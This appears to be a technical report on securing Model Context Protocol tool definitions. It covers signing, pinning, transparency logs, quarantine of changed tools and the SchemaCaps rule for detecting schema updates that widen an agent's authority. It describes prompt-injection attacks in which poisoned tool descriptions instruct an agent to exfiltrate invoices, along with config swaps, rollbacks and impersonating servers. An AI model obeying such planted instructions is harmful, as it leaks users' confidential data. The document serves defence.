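An authority could also check each publisher and certify its key. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that companies such as Anthropic and JetBrains run authorities for their own platforms. Commercial publishers would prove control of a domain, and open-source developers would prove control of an account at a package registry. Customers would then need to trust only a few authorities, but one careless authority could certify an impostor.

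The client also has to limit which tools each key is valid for. If it accepted any trusted supplier's key for any tool, someone who had broken into a weather service could use its key to sign a false definition of `convert_currency`. The client should accept only the currency company's key for that company's server.

### Stolen keys, old versions and missing signatures

If someone steals the publisher's private key, existing customers' pins still detect a changed definition, but new customers have no pins. The publisher has to revoke the key, which means announcing that clients should no longer accept it.

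In MCPS, clients at L4 must check for revocation and refuse the passport if they cannot get an answer. Clients at L1 to L3 do not check by default. Clients get the address for the check from the trust authority's published information or their own settings, because a thief could supply an address that always confirmed the stolen key. Maloyan and Namiot propose a four-hour limit for emergency revocations, with clients receiving updates every hour. A thief could then use a key for about five hours after the owner reported the theft. Metere supports expiry dates for keys but leaves revocation to future work.

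Revoking a stolen key also invalidates the definitions that the publisher signed with it before the theft. A client cannot safely accept signatures just because they have an earlier date, since the thief can backdate a signature. In MCPS, the author's signature does not cover the date, so anyone can alter it. The publisher therefore has to sign its current definitions again with a new key.

An attacker can also carry out a rollback, which means misusing an old definition, without stealing a key. Suppose the currency company signed a version with the `note` argument in spring and removed it in summer after a customer complained. An intruder on the company's server can send the spring version with its original signature, which is still valid.

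A version number inside the signed text lets a client refuse anything older than the newest version it has accepted. ETDI includes one, but leaves the treatment of older versions to local policy. A developer who copied its pseudocode would get a client that logged a warning and then stored the old version as approved. MCPS has no version number in its tool signatures. If a server sent an older signed definition, a client that had pinned a newer one would detect the changed hash, but a new customer's client would have no pinned hash to compare and would accept the older definition.

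Version numbers alone do not help a new customer, whose client has no later version to compare against. The publisher can solve this by also signing a statement that names the current version and expires after a short time. An intruder can then repeat an old statement only until it expires. The Update Framework, an established design for software updates that Metere cites, uses this method.

An attacker who cannot produce a valid signature may instead remove the existing one, so that the definition looks like one from a publisher who doesn't sign. A client that accepts unsigned tools will then accept it. With AttestMCP, the client records which servers have presented valid credentials and warns the user if one later stops presenting them. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that this does not help the first time a client contacts a server. The firm can avoid the problem by recording in its settings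 that the currency company signs its definitions, and treating a missing signature as an invalid one.

As a further defence, MCPS has both sides sign a hash of the opening handshake to confirm that they have the same messages. However, an attacker who removes the MCPS fields in both directions can prevent this check, because each side then appears to the other not to support MCPS. A client with a minimum level above L0 would disconnect.

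### Transparency logs

A dishonest company could sign a harmless definition for most customers and a poisoned one for the bookkeeper, and both signatures would be valid. A shared lock file can reveal the difference within one firm, but customers who don't know each other don't share one.

A transparency log is a shared public list of signed tool definitions. Its operator can add entries but cannot remove any without being detected. The publisher logs every definition it signs, and clients refuse any definition that comes without proof that it was logged.

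To make such proofs short, the log's software hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. The proof for one entry consists of the neighbouring hash at each level. The client combines these with the hash of its definition and checks that the result matches the published root. A log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes per proof, or 20 for a million entries. A similar calculation shows that a new root still includes everything under an older one.

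To attack the bookkeeper, the company would then have to publish the poisoned definition where other customers and researchers could find it. An honest company could also watch the log for definitions it had never signed, and so discover that someone had stolen its key. Web browsers use similar logs to expose false website certificates.

A log helps to detect an attack but does not prevent it, because the bookkeeper may use the poisoned tool before anyone reads the entry. Somebody has to read and judge the entries, so the log should contain the full definitions, not just their hashes. The log's operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, so clients need to compare roots or rely on independent witnesses who sign them. Companies with private tools may not want to publish their definitions at all.

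None of the four schemes requires publishers to log tool definitions. Metere mentions a transparency log only as one possible basis for deciding which keys to trust. His system keeps a tamper-evident audit log of the client's decisions, but that log cannot show what other customers received.

### A server that copies another

An impostor can send an exact copy of a genuine tool definition. jkelly-dev1 tested this with two servers. The second reported the first one's name and offered a byte-for-byte copy of a tool the user had already approved.

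| Pin stored under | Trusted server | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| The name the server reports | Match | Match |
| The command that starts the server | Match | No pin found |

The client looks up the stored pin for the server and tool, then compares hashes. If an impostor server copies a trusted tool's definition, the hashes match, so only the lookup can reveal the impostor. When the client looks up the pin by the name the server reports, the impostor can give the trusted server's name, and the client finds that server's pin and sends the user's data to the impostor. Looking up the pin by launch command prevents this, because the command comes from the client's own settings and the impostor can't choose it. The client finds no pin for the impostor and blocks the tool until someone reviews it.

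A remote server has no launch command, so the client should store the pin under the web origin given in its own settings. The connection's certificate then shows whether the client has reached that site. The Model Context Protocol's tools page warns against using the name a server reports for itself even to distinguish tools that share a name, because two servers can report the same server name.

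A signature on the definition does not by itself prevent impersonation, because the impostor can copy the signature too. The contents that ETDI signs do not include the server's address, so a complete copy would pass. Bhatt and colleagues write that signatures make simple impersonation computationally infeasible, but this is true only if the impostor changes the definition.

MCPS lets the author include a web origin in the signed text, so the client can detect a definition that came from the wrong site. However, the field is optional and the draft only recommends the check. The signatures on messages give stronger protection, because an impostor lacks the private key for the genuine server's passport. Metere's statements can optionally include a signed list of permitted hosts.

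A launch command can also identify the wrong program. If it downloads the latest version of a package each time, someone who takes over the package can change what the command starts. The command may also be unsafe the first time it runs. Maloyan and Namiot found that 73% of 127 installation guides for MCP servers told users to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. For a local server, the firm should therefore also record the package's exact version and hash.

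### Signed but malicious definitions

Critics of signing object that a malicious publisher can easily sign a poisoned definition. Sharif agrees, and advises developers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. Like a pin, a signature does not cover the program behind the tool.

The usual reply is that signing provides accountability rather than safety. If the firm keeps a poisoned definition and its signature, it can prove to others that those exact words were signed with the currency company's key. The company could not blame an intruder on its web server, though it could still claim that someone stole its key. Other customers could then stop accepting anything signed with that key.

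This argument is convincing for an established company, which has customers and a reputation to lose, but weak for an unknown publisher, who can abandon one key and generate another in seconds. Accountability also comes too late for the bookkeeper, whose data has already leaked by the time anyone examines the signature.

A firm with a dozen tools is better off starting with pins than with signatures, because it can pin each full definition under the server's configured address without waiting for its suppliers or for a change to MCP. Signatures become more valuable as suppliers issue more updates, because the firm can reject changes that the publisher did not sign and review only the rest.

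## Whether clients ask again when a tool changes

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft published a scenario about a finance team whose AI agent helps analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can use the team's list of approved suppliers, its email and an outside service that checks bank details. The team's service owner has reviewed and approved the outside service, without a separate security review. Later, a developer updates the service. The tool keeps its name and the summary that users see, but its description now contains a hidden instruction for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the bank-details check.

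In this setup nobody has to approve the new description, so it takes effect at once. Microsoft calls this "silent re-trust". An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent reads the invoices with the analyst's permissions and sends a summary to the service. The service returns a plausible answer and passes the data to an attacker. Each of these steps may be normal for the agent, so the default alerts may not go off.

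The team and the service are fictional. Microsoft writes that the techniques behind the scenario appeared in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, but it discloses no details of any affected organisation. The statement may refer to poisoned descriptions in general, not only to ones that changed after approval. Outsiders cannot easily search for cases, because the public MCP registry keeps no old tool definitions.

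### Rug pulls, updates and hidden changes

A rug pull is a change that makes a tool worse for its users after they have approved the tool. The supplier may have planned the change from the start, or an intruder may make it on an honest supplier's server.

Ordinary and malicious updates both reach the client as a new definition under the old name. A reviewer can judge how a change would affect the firm, but usually cannot know the supplier's motives. The client should therefore ask about the change whether or not it looks malicious. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) advises teams to record each tool's description, schema and permissions at deployment, and to review later changes before the tool is used in sensitive work.

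If a supplier changes only the program behind the tool, the client has no difference to show anyone, so asking again gives no protection.

### What MCP tells a client about a change

MCP has a notification for changed tool lists, `notifications/tools/list_changed`. Under the July 2026 revision, a client that wants these notices opens a stream to the server and asks for them. When the list changes, the server sends a message with no details, and the client requests the list again. The specification does not require the client to compare the old and new definitions or ask for consent again, so in a client that does not pin definitions, the notification only makes a poisoned description arrive sooner.

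The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that servers announce changes to their tool lists, and an attacker has little reason to do so. It also forbids servers to change the list as a side effect of other requests, which prohibits a server from behaving well until its first call and then switching its tools. But a client cannot see why a list has changed, so the rule restrains only honest suppliers.

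Notifications from honest servers can also arrive late. On the newer protocol, Claude Code receives them over a stream that it holds open, but some servers keep closing such streams. According to Anthropic, once Claude Code has reopened a stream five times in an hour, it waits about six hours before trying again and keeps the old tool list in the meantime.

### How long a list stays fresh

The server sends a `ttlMs` value with every tool list, giving the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh after receiving it. The client need not request the list again during that time unless a notification arrives. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls the value a hint and not a guarantee, because the server may change its tools earlier. The client may also check earlier, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* lets it decide whether to follow the value.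 Servers built with the official Python kit send 0 by default, so the list is stale immediately.

Caching saves traffic, but a client usually compares hashes when it fetches a list. If the client follows `ttlMs`, the server controls how often it makes this comparison. jkelly-dev1 simulated twelve calls, 30 seconds apart, to a server that set `ttlMs` to 300 seconds and changed a tool after the client had trusted it.

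| Client's rule | List requests | Exposed calls | Refused calls | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the server's 300 seconds | 2 | 9 | 2 | 300 s |
| Follow it up to 60 seconds | 6 | 1 | 10 | 60 s |
| Check before every call | 12 | 0 | 11 | 30 s |

An exposed call is one that the client would have made after the tool changed but before the client detected the change. If the client makes one call every *d* seconds, the window is *T* seconds, and the tool changes right after the first call, there are *T/d* − 1 exposed calls, which here is 300/30 − 1 = 9. The software kit in the test limits the window to 24 hours. At the same rate of calls, a server that requested the full 24 hours could receive 2,879 exposed calls before the client requested the tool list again. The simulation sent real list requests, but it simulated the passage of time and invoked no tools.

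An exposed call does not necessarily leak anything. Until the client fetches the list again, the model still reads the old, approved description, so a newly planted instruction cannot reach it. The danger is that the client keeps sending data to a server that has changed, perhaps because an intruder now controls it. The firm would see a hash mismatch only when the client next fetches the list, so a long window delays the warning.

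jkelly-dev1 considers a check before every call reasonable for four tools but not for four hundred. A firm could limit the window to a minute and add an immediate check before any call that sends confidential data or is hard to undo.

The client also needs a rule for failed checks. MCP allows a client to keep using an old tool list if the server cannot supply a new one, and Claude Code does this. A malicious server could therefore reject every request for a new list but still accept calls, and the client would never discover a change to its tools. For a sensitive tool, the client should refuse the call when the check fails.

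Some clients keep a server's tool list after a session ends. Claude Code can cache the list and offer those tools at the start of the next session, connecting to the server only when the model first calls one of them. The cache is off by default, except for accounts where Anthropic has enabled it in a gradual rollout.

### What eight products do with a changed tool

Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products on 30 September 2026 to find out what happens when an approved tool's input schema widens, so that the tool accepts something it previously did not. For the products they could run, they wrote a server that changed its `read_file` tool mid-session. The new schema dropped a sandbox restriction and added an argument for an outside web address, while the name and description stayed the same. After the server announced the change, the researchers had each client fetch the tool list and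 make a call that only the new schema allowed.

| Product | Version | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | 1.31.0 | Test and source code | Sent the wider call; reports changes only to code that the developer adds |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | Test and source code | Sent the wider call; reports changes only to code that the developer adds |
| Vercel AI SDK | 7.0.123, with MCP package 2.0.63 | Test and source code | Silent by default; an optional function reports a change |
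| VS Code, agent mode | 1.139.1 | Source code | Approvals follow the tool's name and survive the change |
| Claude Code | 2.1.285 | Documentation | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | 2.16120.0 | Documentation | Not determinable |
| Cursor | 3.22 | Documentation | Not determinable |
| mcp-scan | 0.4.2 | Test and source code | No warning, because it hashed only the description |

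The researchers found no product that asked for approval again after a tool changed, either in their own observations or in documentation. Claude Desktop and Cursor may still do so, since both are closed products and their documentation does not settle the question. The entry for Claude Code is also based only on documentation.

Three of the eight are software kits, whose makers leave approval to the developers who use them. Failing to ask again when a tool changes is less of a fault in a kit than in a finished application, but an application built on one will accept changed tools unless its developer adds a check. In VS Code, a user who gives a tool lasting approval is in effect approving any definition that later appears under that name.

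The test changed only the schema, but permission rules that match tools by name alone would miss a new description too. The survey left out add-on programs such as mcpseal, which block changed definitions. A firm whose client lacks this check can get it from such a program.

Claude Code has had many releases since September, but the release notes for 30 October to 10 November (Anthropic, 2026) list no new or changed feature that asks users to reapprove a tool that has changed. Anthropic's November documentation still describes refreshing the tool list after a notification and does not mention asking the user for consent again.

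### When a server's launch command changes

A client can also fail to ask again earlier, before it receives any tool definitions. To use a local server, Claude Code runs a command from a settings file, often `.mcp.json` in the project's folder. Anyone who can change that file can change which program runs on the developer's machine. Pinning the tool definitions cannot prevent this, because the client has to start the program before it can request the definitions.

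Belt found in *MCP Config Swap* that Claude Code versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63 remembered an approved server only by name. The user saw the command and its arguments when first approving the server. If someone later replaced the command but kept the name, Claude Code started the new program in the next session without asking the user again.

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a related case. The maintainer of an open-source project tells Claude Code to trust the project's folder. Months later, the maintainer switches to a contributor's branch to review it. The branch contains a settings file that lists a server with a familiar-sounding name and a hostile command. When the maintainer opens Claude Code, the command runs with the maintainer's privileges before they type anything.

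Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". Under its workspace trust model, a user who trusts a folder also trusts any configuration added to it later, including from other branches. The company compared this to Workspace Trust in VS Code and said the trust prompt was not meant to protect against malicious changes to a repository the user had already trusted. It similarly told Belt that an attacker who can change a project's settings file already has considerable trust within that project.

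Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that the security firm raised the same problem in February 2026 with Anthropic, with OpenAI about Codex CLI, and with Google about Gemini CLI. None of the three companies accepted it as a security flaw. OpenAI argued that asking users again after every change could lead to approval fatigue.

Anthropic's position fits how developers work. After fetching a project's latest code, they often run its tests and build scripts, which could do the same damage without a prompt. Anthropic also expects users to catch malicious changes through code review. In Immersive Labs' case, however, the maintainer opened the branch to review it, and the command ran before the maintainer could do so.

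The comparison with VS Code is also incomplete. According to VS Code's documentation, which Mindgard quotes, the editor asks for confirmation when an MCP server's configuration changes, as well as asking whether the user trusts the folder. Cursor had the same weakness in 2025, when it tied approval to a server's name and not its command. Cursor treated this as a vulnerability and released a fix within thirteen days.

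Immersive Labs and Mindgard both propose that when a user grants trust, the client should hash the files that can start programs. If a file later changed, the client would show the changes and ask again before running anything. Immersive Labs concedes that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored hashes, and that some users would approve without reading. Approval fatigue is a weaker objection here than for individual tool calls, because a project's server settings seldom change. Mindgard expects most users to see no extra prompts in a typical week, but has not measured this.

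According to Anthropic's November documentation, interactive sessions prompt the user before using servers from a project's settings file, but Immersive Labs reported that a newly added server started without a prompt. Developers who review other people's branches should therefore read the settings files before opening an agent in the project folder.

### A quarantine for new and changed tools

A client that asks again needs a rule for handling the tool until it gets an answer. A workable design gives every tool one of three states.

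| State | Condition | Does the model read the definition? | Can the model call the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | No approval on record | No | No |
| Approved | The hash matches the approved one | Yes | Yes, subject to call review |
| Changed | The hash differs from the approved one | No | No |

MCPProxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine* describes a program that sits between agents and servers. The program hides new and changed tools from the search that agents use to find tools, and it returns an error if an agent tries to call one. An administrator can still see these tools and approve or block each one.

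The client has to hide the definition from the model as well as block calls to the tool, because a poisoned description can influence a model that never calls the tool. Blocking is still necessary after the definition is hidden, since the tool's name may remain earlier in the conversation and lead the model to propose a call.

If a server's identity changes, the client should suspend all of that server's tools, as Ameur and colleagues' prototype does. The prototype also checks every call against the approved schema. It added about half a millisecond per call, which is too little delay to justify leaving these checks out.

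#### Showing the difference

The reviewer needs to see what has changed, with the old and new text side by side. If the currency company added the `note` argument, the client could show this:

```text
convert_currency: changed since approval on 1 December 2026

Field:   inputSchema.properties.note
Before:  (absent)
Now:     { "type": "string", "description": "Purpose of the conversion" }

All other fields: unchanged
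```

jkelly-dev1's program likewise names the changed field, and it keeps its own copy of the approved definition for the comparison. The full new definition should be one click away, because an added sentence can alter the meaning of an old one.

A client can compare only the parts of a tool definition that it has stored. MCPProxy keeps the old and new descriptions and input schemas, but its hash leaves out titles, annotations and output schemas, so a tool would remain approved after a change to any of these.

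#### Who may approve a change

The client should send the question to whoever approved the original definition, in this case the office manager. The bookkeeper is a poor choice because the question would interrupt a task they want to finish. Microsoft recommends documenting an owner for every third-party server and reviewing a changed description as strictly as a change to the agent's own instructions. A larger organisation could also require a second approval from its security staff for tools that handle confidential data.

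The agent must not be able to approve its own tools. MCPProxy accepts approvals through a terminal command as well as a web page, so a coding agent that can run commands under the same user account might be able to release a tool from quarantine. Requiring a separate login that the agent does not have would prevent this. MCPProxy also records who approved each tool and when, so an auditor can look for approvals that no person remembers giving.

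Two shortcuts in MCPProxy weaken the review. Approving a new server also approves its first set of tools, so the administrator has to read their definitions first. Another setting automatically approves new tools from a chosen server but still quarantines changed ones, so a supplier could avoid the quarantine by offering the altered tool under a new name. The documentation also recommends this setting as a way to avoid approving every update, which contradicts its statement that changed tools still need approval. An administrator should test the setting before relying on it.

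A server may also return to the approved definition while the tool is in quarantine. The hash then matches again, and the client could release the tool automatically. But a change that disappears after an hour may be a sign of an intrusion, so for a tool that receives invoices, the office manager should first ask the supplier what happened.

#### Agents that work unattended

Claude Code cannot show its approval prompt in command-line runs with the `-p` option, in programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK or in most cloud sessions, so it loads a project's servers there without asking. An operator can avoid this by starting Claude Code with `--strict-mcp-config`, which limits it to servers that the operator lists.

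On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added a Claude Code setting called `denyInsteadOfPrompting`. With it, Claude Code denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for a permission prompt, and the agent continues its work. This is a good default for unattended agents, but it does not detect changed tools. If an existing rule allows a tool by name, the call goes through without a prompt, whatever the tool's new definition contains.

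Suppose the firm's agent converts the day's invoices every night, and one night it finds that `convert_currency` has changed. The client should refuse the call, return an error that gives the reason, and notify the office manager. The agent can continue with work that doesn't need the converter and leave the invoices for the morning. It should not switch to another conversion tool or use an exchange rate from the model's memory, since nobody at the firm has agreed to either.

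A separate program could reduce such delays by fetching the tool list in the afternoon, so that the office manager can review a change before the nightly run. MCP permits these regular checks if the program varies their timing and slows down when requests fail. The client still has to compare the hashes again at night, because the supplier can change the tool after the office manager has gone home.

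## Which changes give a tool more authority

Suspending a tool after every change is safe but adds to approval fatigue. A test from ordinary software maintenance, whether an update breaks existing calls, would let a client ask for approval less often. It would also miss updates that keep every old call working but let the agent do something new.

Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer, made such an update. In version 0.1.34, its tool `execute_command` accepted the arguments `command` and `timeout_ms` and rejected any others. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument, `shell`, which names the program that interprets the command. The release notes, Desktop Commander's *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, present this as a convenience for users such as those on Windows who switch between PowerShell and Command Prompt.

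The same line of text can do different things in different shells. Suppose a firm lets its agent run only commands on an approved list written with one shell in mind. Ameur and colleagues point out that once the agent can choose the shell, the firm can no longer tell from the list what may run. The schema also accepts any text as the value of `shell`, not just the names of known shells. In a fork of the server that appears in Glama's *execute command*, the argument has no description for a reviewer to read.

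### Compatibility and non-amplification

Let *S* be a tool's approved input schema, *S′* the schema after an update, and [*S*] the set of all calls that *S* accepts. The update is backward compatible if

[*S*] ⊆ [*S′*]

mcp-contracts (2026), an open-source program that compares versions of MCP tools, grades changes largely by whether the new schema accepts every call that the old one accepted. It labels a new required argument "breaking" and a new tool "safe". These labels suit a developer who wants existing workflows to keep running, but a firm that controls what its agents can do would count a new tool as added authority.

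Ameur and colleagues ask a different question, which concerns authority-bearing arguments. The value of such an argument decides what the tool acts on, where data goes, on whose behalf the tool acts or how it runs something. `shell` is one example, and the web address to which a service sends its results is another. A limit on the number of search results is not. Let *K* contain all the authority-bearing arguments, along with any undeclared fields that the schema lets through, and let π*ₖ*[*S*] be the combinations of values that *K* can take in calls that *S* accepts. The update is non-amplifying if

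π*ₖ*[*S′*] ⊆ π*ₖ*[*S*]

A non-amplifying update adds nothing to the agent's authority, because the new schema allows no value or combination of values for *K* that the old one ruled out. Compatibility requires the opposite inclusion, so that callers can still use everything the old schema allowed.

#### Effective values

A call can leave out an optional argument, and the omission may matter as much as a value would. Ameur and colleagues therefore compare effective values. An argument's effective value is the value given in the call or, if the call gives none, the default declared in the schema. If there is no default either, the effective value is ⊥, which means that the server determines the value. An empty string and the JSON value `null` are different from ⊥ because the caller has to send them.

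Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found neighbouring releases in which the same omission had opposite effects. If a call to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server makes the repository public, while version 1.4 makes it private. The Azure server switched public network access on until version 2.0.0-beta.32, which added an argument for it that is off by default. In both cases the newer release is safer, so the danger comes from rolling back to the older one. Comparing effective values can reveal such a reversal only if the schema declares the default, because a default that exists only in the server's code counts as ⊥ in both releases.

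#### Five changes to `convert_currency`

The approved schema of `convert_currency` is closed, meaning that it rejects undeclared arguments. JSON Schema objects are open unless the author closes them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Establish JSON Schema 2020-12 as default dialect*, even a tool meant to take no arguments accepts any properties if its schema specifies only that the input is an object.

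Suppose the currency company adds the optional free-text argument `note`. Previously no valid call could contain a note, so the only effective value was ⊥. Afterwards any text is possible:

π*ₙₒₜₑ*[*S*] = {⊥}

π*ₙₒₜₑ*[*S′*] = {⊥} ∪ {all texts}

Old calls remain valid, so the update is compatible. It is also amplifying if *K* includes `note`, because the set of values has grown.

Now suppose the firm had approved a version with an optional `date` argument, and the company then makes the date required. Calls without a date fail, so the update is incompatible. But it is non-amplifying, because it only removes ⊥ from the values the firm had already accepted.

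| Change to `convert_currency` | Do old calls stay valid? | Does the schema allow new values? |
|---|---|---|
| Add an optional `note` | Yes | Yes |
| Open the schema to undeclared arguments | Yes | Yes |
| Make the optional `date` required | No | No |
| Add a new required `purpose` | No | Yes |
| Reword the description | Yes | No |

Whether `note` belongs in *K* is debatable. Ameur and colleagues do not count free content as authority-bearing, since it doesn't direct the tool's action. But free text sent to another company's tool can carry confidential data out of the firm. The default form of their rule avoids this problem by treating every argument as authority-bearing.

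### The SchemaCaps rule, step by step

SchemaCaps is a rule a client uses to decide whether an approval is still valid after an update. The client can keep its own list of arguments that someone has judged harmless, and the server cannot influence this list. Without a list, the rule is "label-free", meaning every argument belongs to *K*.

1. Compare the server's identity with the stored one. If the launch command or the reported name has changed, suspend the tool.
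2. Check the client's own list. If it now marks an argument as harmless that it previously treated as authority-bearing, suspend the tool.
3. Compare the annotations. Suspend the tool if it no longer claims to be read-only, or if it now declares that it can destroy data or reach outside parties.
4. Compare the input schemas. If they are identical, keep the approval, even if the description or title has changed.
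5. Look in the old schema for keywords that make one argument depend on another, and for references that the client cannot resolve. If there are any, suspend the tool, because the remaining checks would be unreliable.
6. Go through the arguments one by one, except those on the harmless list. Suspend the tool if one is new in a closed schema, has become optional, newly accepts `null` or has a different default. Do the same if an argument that was required or had a default has disappeared, or if the schema now lets through undeclared fields that it used to reject.
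7. For each remaining argument, check that the old schema allowed every value that the new one allows. Suspend the tool unless the answer is a clear yes.
8. If the update has passed every check, transfer the approval to the new schema and add a signed entry to a log.

When the client suspends a tool, the person in charge can approve the new version, tighten the firm's own limits on the arguments, or reject it.

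The first step matters because some servers move to a different host while keeping their registry name. *Same Name, Different Server* reports that 370 registered servers, or 4.2% of those with more than one version, changed their remote address in this way. The SchemaCaps prototype handles only local servers, so a client for remote ones would have to compare web addresses instead of launch commands.

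The third step catches a tool that is no longer marked read-only, but not a tool that deletes records and is newly marked read-only. The new marking leads some clients to stop asking the user before calling the tool, so a firm that adopts the rule should suspend a tool after any change to its annotations.

The fifth step exists because checking each argument separately can miss a new combination. Suppose a tool identifies a project by `id` or `full_path`, and its schema requires at least one of them. If an update removes that requirement, each argument's possible values stay the same, but a caller who could previously omit either argument can now omit both and leave the choice of project to the server. Such dependencies were rare in real servers, and the client failed to reach a decision in only 20 cases. These dependencies may become more common now that MCP allows the full vocabulary of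 JSON Schema in input schemas.

Opening a schema needs its own check because a supplier could open the schema in one update and declare an argument for an outside address in a later one. The second update would allow nothing new, since the open schema already let the agent send a field with that name. The rule therefore catches the first update.

*MCP-38* describes a slower attack, in which many small changes, none of them alarming, turn a harmless tool into a malicious one. The rule prevents this for anything visible in the schema, because if each version allows nothing beyond the previous one, no version can allow anything beyond the first.

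### What Ameur and colleagues proved and what they tested

The result about chains is proved in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof also covers the definition of non-amplification and the condition under which a client may check arguments separately, but it assumes that the client has judged each update correctly. The handling of effective values and undeclared fields is supported by written argument and tests instead.

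Judging a single update is hard because no program can decide, for every pair of schemas, whether one allows only what the other allows. Ameur and colleagues use an existing checker, *jsonsubschema*, and suspend the tool whenever the checker returns no answer. On 314 generated pairs in which the new schema allowed something extra, the checker missed the addition 37 times. After the researchers corrected how it handles true-or-false arguments and added a random search for counterexamples, it missed none. The check runs once per changed tool, and typically took 22 milliseconds, with a maximum of 10.5 seconds.

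Testing also exposed mistakes in the rule. The version that the conference's reviewers saw accepted 27 of 330 amplifying changes in a generated benchmark. In 24 of them, an argument that was required or had a default was removed from a closed schema, which left the server to choose its value. The automatic check that the researchers had run on real servers would also have missed such changes, so its clean result was weaker evidence than it seemed. After they fixed the rule, it missed none of the 330 changes and none of 333 in a second set. However, the same people wrote the rule and the benchmark generator, and the benchmark under-represents large schemas.

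To demonstrate SchemaCaps, the researchers replaced the model with a script that always obeyed an injected instruction. This is enough to test the client, whose decision doesn't depend on the model, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would use a new argument. The researchers also replayed six real updates, including ones that added `shell` to Desktop Commander, a webhook address to the web-scraping server Firecrawl and a target project to GitLab's server. A compatibility rule accepted all six, while SchemaCaps suspended the tool each time.

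### The pilot on 39 servers

The pilot covered 604 releases of 39 server packages, the same set used to measure how often a pin interrupts. The third-party servers in the set were the most downloaded of those that run locally and list their tools without real credentials.

The researchers found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed between successive releases. In 580 of them, every old call stayed valid, but 412 of those 580 changes (71%) also allowed something that the old schema had not. The most common kinds were a new argument in a closed schema (167 changes), a wider range of values (134) and a schema newly open to undeclared fields (129). Some changes could count as more than one kind.

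#### Which widened arguments carried authority

A wider range for a page number is harmless, so Ameur and colleagues also counted the changes that added or widened an authority-bearing argument. A program that classified arguments by their names flagged 84 such changes. Two of the researchers separately labelled 176 arguments without seeing the program's results. They agreed on 84% of them, and a third researcher settled the other 29. Most of the disagreements came from one person's "unsure" answers. The final labels confirmed 66 of the 84 changes and added 10 that the program had missed, for a total of at least 76.

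The total is a minimum because the researchers looked for missed cases only among newly added arguments. It also depends on their notion of authority, and they discarded a first round of labels because it applied that notion too mechanically. Outside annotators might get a somewhat different number.

Argument names are a poor basis for an automatic decision. A quarter of the arguments the program flagged carried no authority, and it found at most 60% of the arguments that did carry authority. In the scripted demonstration, it missed a deployment tool whose `env` argument had changed from accepting only `test` to accepting other values too, because `env` matched none of its patterns.

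#### A few servers account for most cases

All 84 flagged changes came from six third-party servers, and two of them produced 62. One, for automating mobile phones, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. The flagged changes make up 14.5% of all compatible ones, but when the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the same packages, the share ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%. The pilot shows that popular servers gain authority through compatible updates, but not how common this is among MCP servers in general. A firm that uses only the reference servers might never encounter such a change.

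### How many questions each rule causes

The table compares four rules on the same releases. Every rule also requires an approval for each of the 907 tools that were entirely new, so the second column of figures includes those approvals.

| Rule | Requests, existing tools | Requests, with new tools | Changes that pass without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin on the full definition | 2,004 | 2,911 | None |
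| Pin on the input schema | 1,197 | 2,104 | 807 to descriptions or titles only |
| SchemaCaps, label-free | 645 | 1,552 | The same 807, and 553 to schemas, mostly narrowings |
| Backward compatibility | 617 | 1,524 | The same 807, and 580 to schemas, of which 412 widen something |

SchemaCaps causes only 28 more requests than the compatibility rule, but different changes trigger them. The office manager would hear about a date that had become compulsory only under the compatibility rule, and about a new choice of shell only under SchemaCaps.

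SchemaCaps makes 68% fewer approval requests than a full pin for existing tools, and 47% fewer when new tools are included. Ameur and colleagues concede that 645 requests over 21 months could still lead people to approve without reading, and they did not measure how many of those requests users would consider needless. In their generated benchmark, the client requested approval for 46% of the changes that added no authority, although real updates contain a different mix of changes.

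A simpler rule comes close to SchemaCaps. A client could ignore defaults and effective values, and suspend a tool if its new schema accepts any call that the old one rejected. This would have caused 693 requests and let through 22 changes that SchemaCaps stopped. SchemaCaps stopped seven of those because they were amplifying and 15 because the client could not decide. A developer who doesn't want to maintain the full rule could start with the simpler one.

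Replacing the label-free default with the name-based program would reduce the requests to 413, but that program misses at least two in five authority-bearing arguments. A list made by someone who knows the tools is a better way to reduce the number of requests.

### Changed descriptions

The savings bring a serious risk, because the fourth step keeps an approval when only the description has changed, and known poisoning attacks mostly put their instructions in descriptions. API Evangelist (2026) observes that a rewritten description does not show up in any schema comparison and passes every check for breaking changes. SchemaCaps excludes injection through descriptions from its scope. A firm that replaced its full pin with SchemaCaps would learn more about new arguments but would no longer notice the most familiar kind of rug pull.

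Argument descriptions are exposed in the same way, although they are part of the schema. In the pilot, the label-free rule silently accepted 159 compatible changes. When the rule accepts a compatible change, the old and new schemas accept exactly the same calls, so these changes can only have altered wording or notation. They probably include reworded argument descriptions.

Even an honest rewording of a tool's description can change what a model does. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked 515 servers through 9,273 versions and found that changes to tool descriptions were among the six most common kinds of update. In one test, the new description of a page-fetching tool mentioned configurable requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then added invalid parameters to the URL, failed to fetch the page and published a list of outdated papers instead of the recent ones the user wanted.

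mcp-contracts takes the risk more seriously than SchemaCaps and marks every changed description with a warning. Its automatic check, however, fails only on breaking changes unless the developer chooses a stricter setting, so a project that relies on the default can still install a poisoned description.

#### A combined rule

The obvious remedy is to suspend a tool if SchemaCaps requires it or if any text has changed. From the pilot's figures one can work out roughly what this would cost:

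645 + 807 = 1,452

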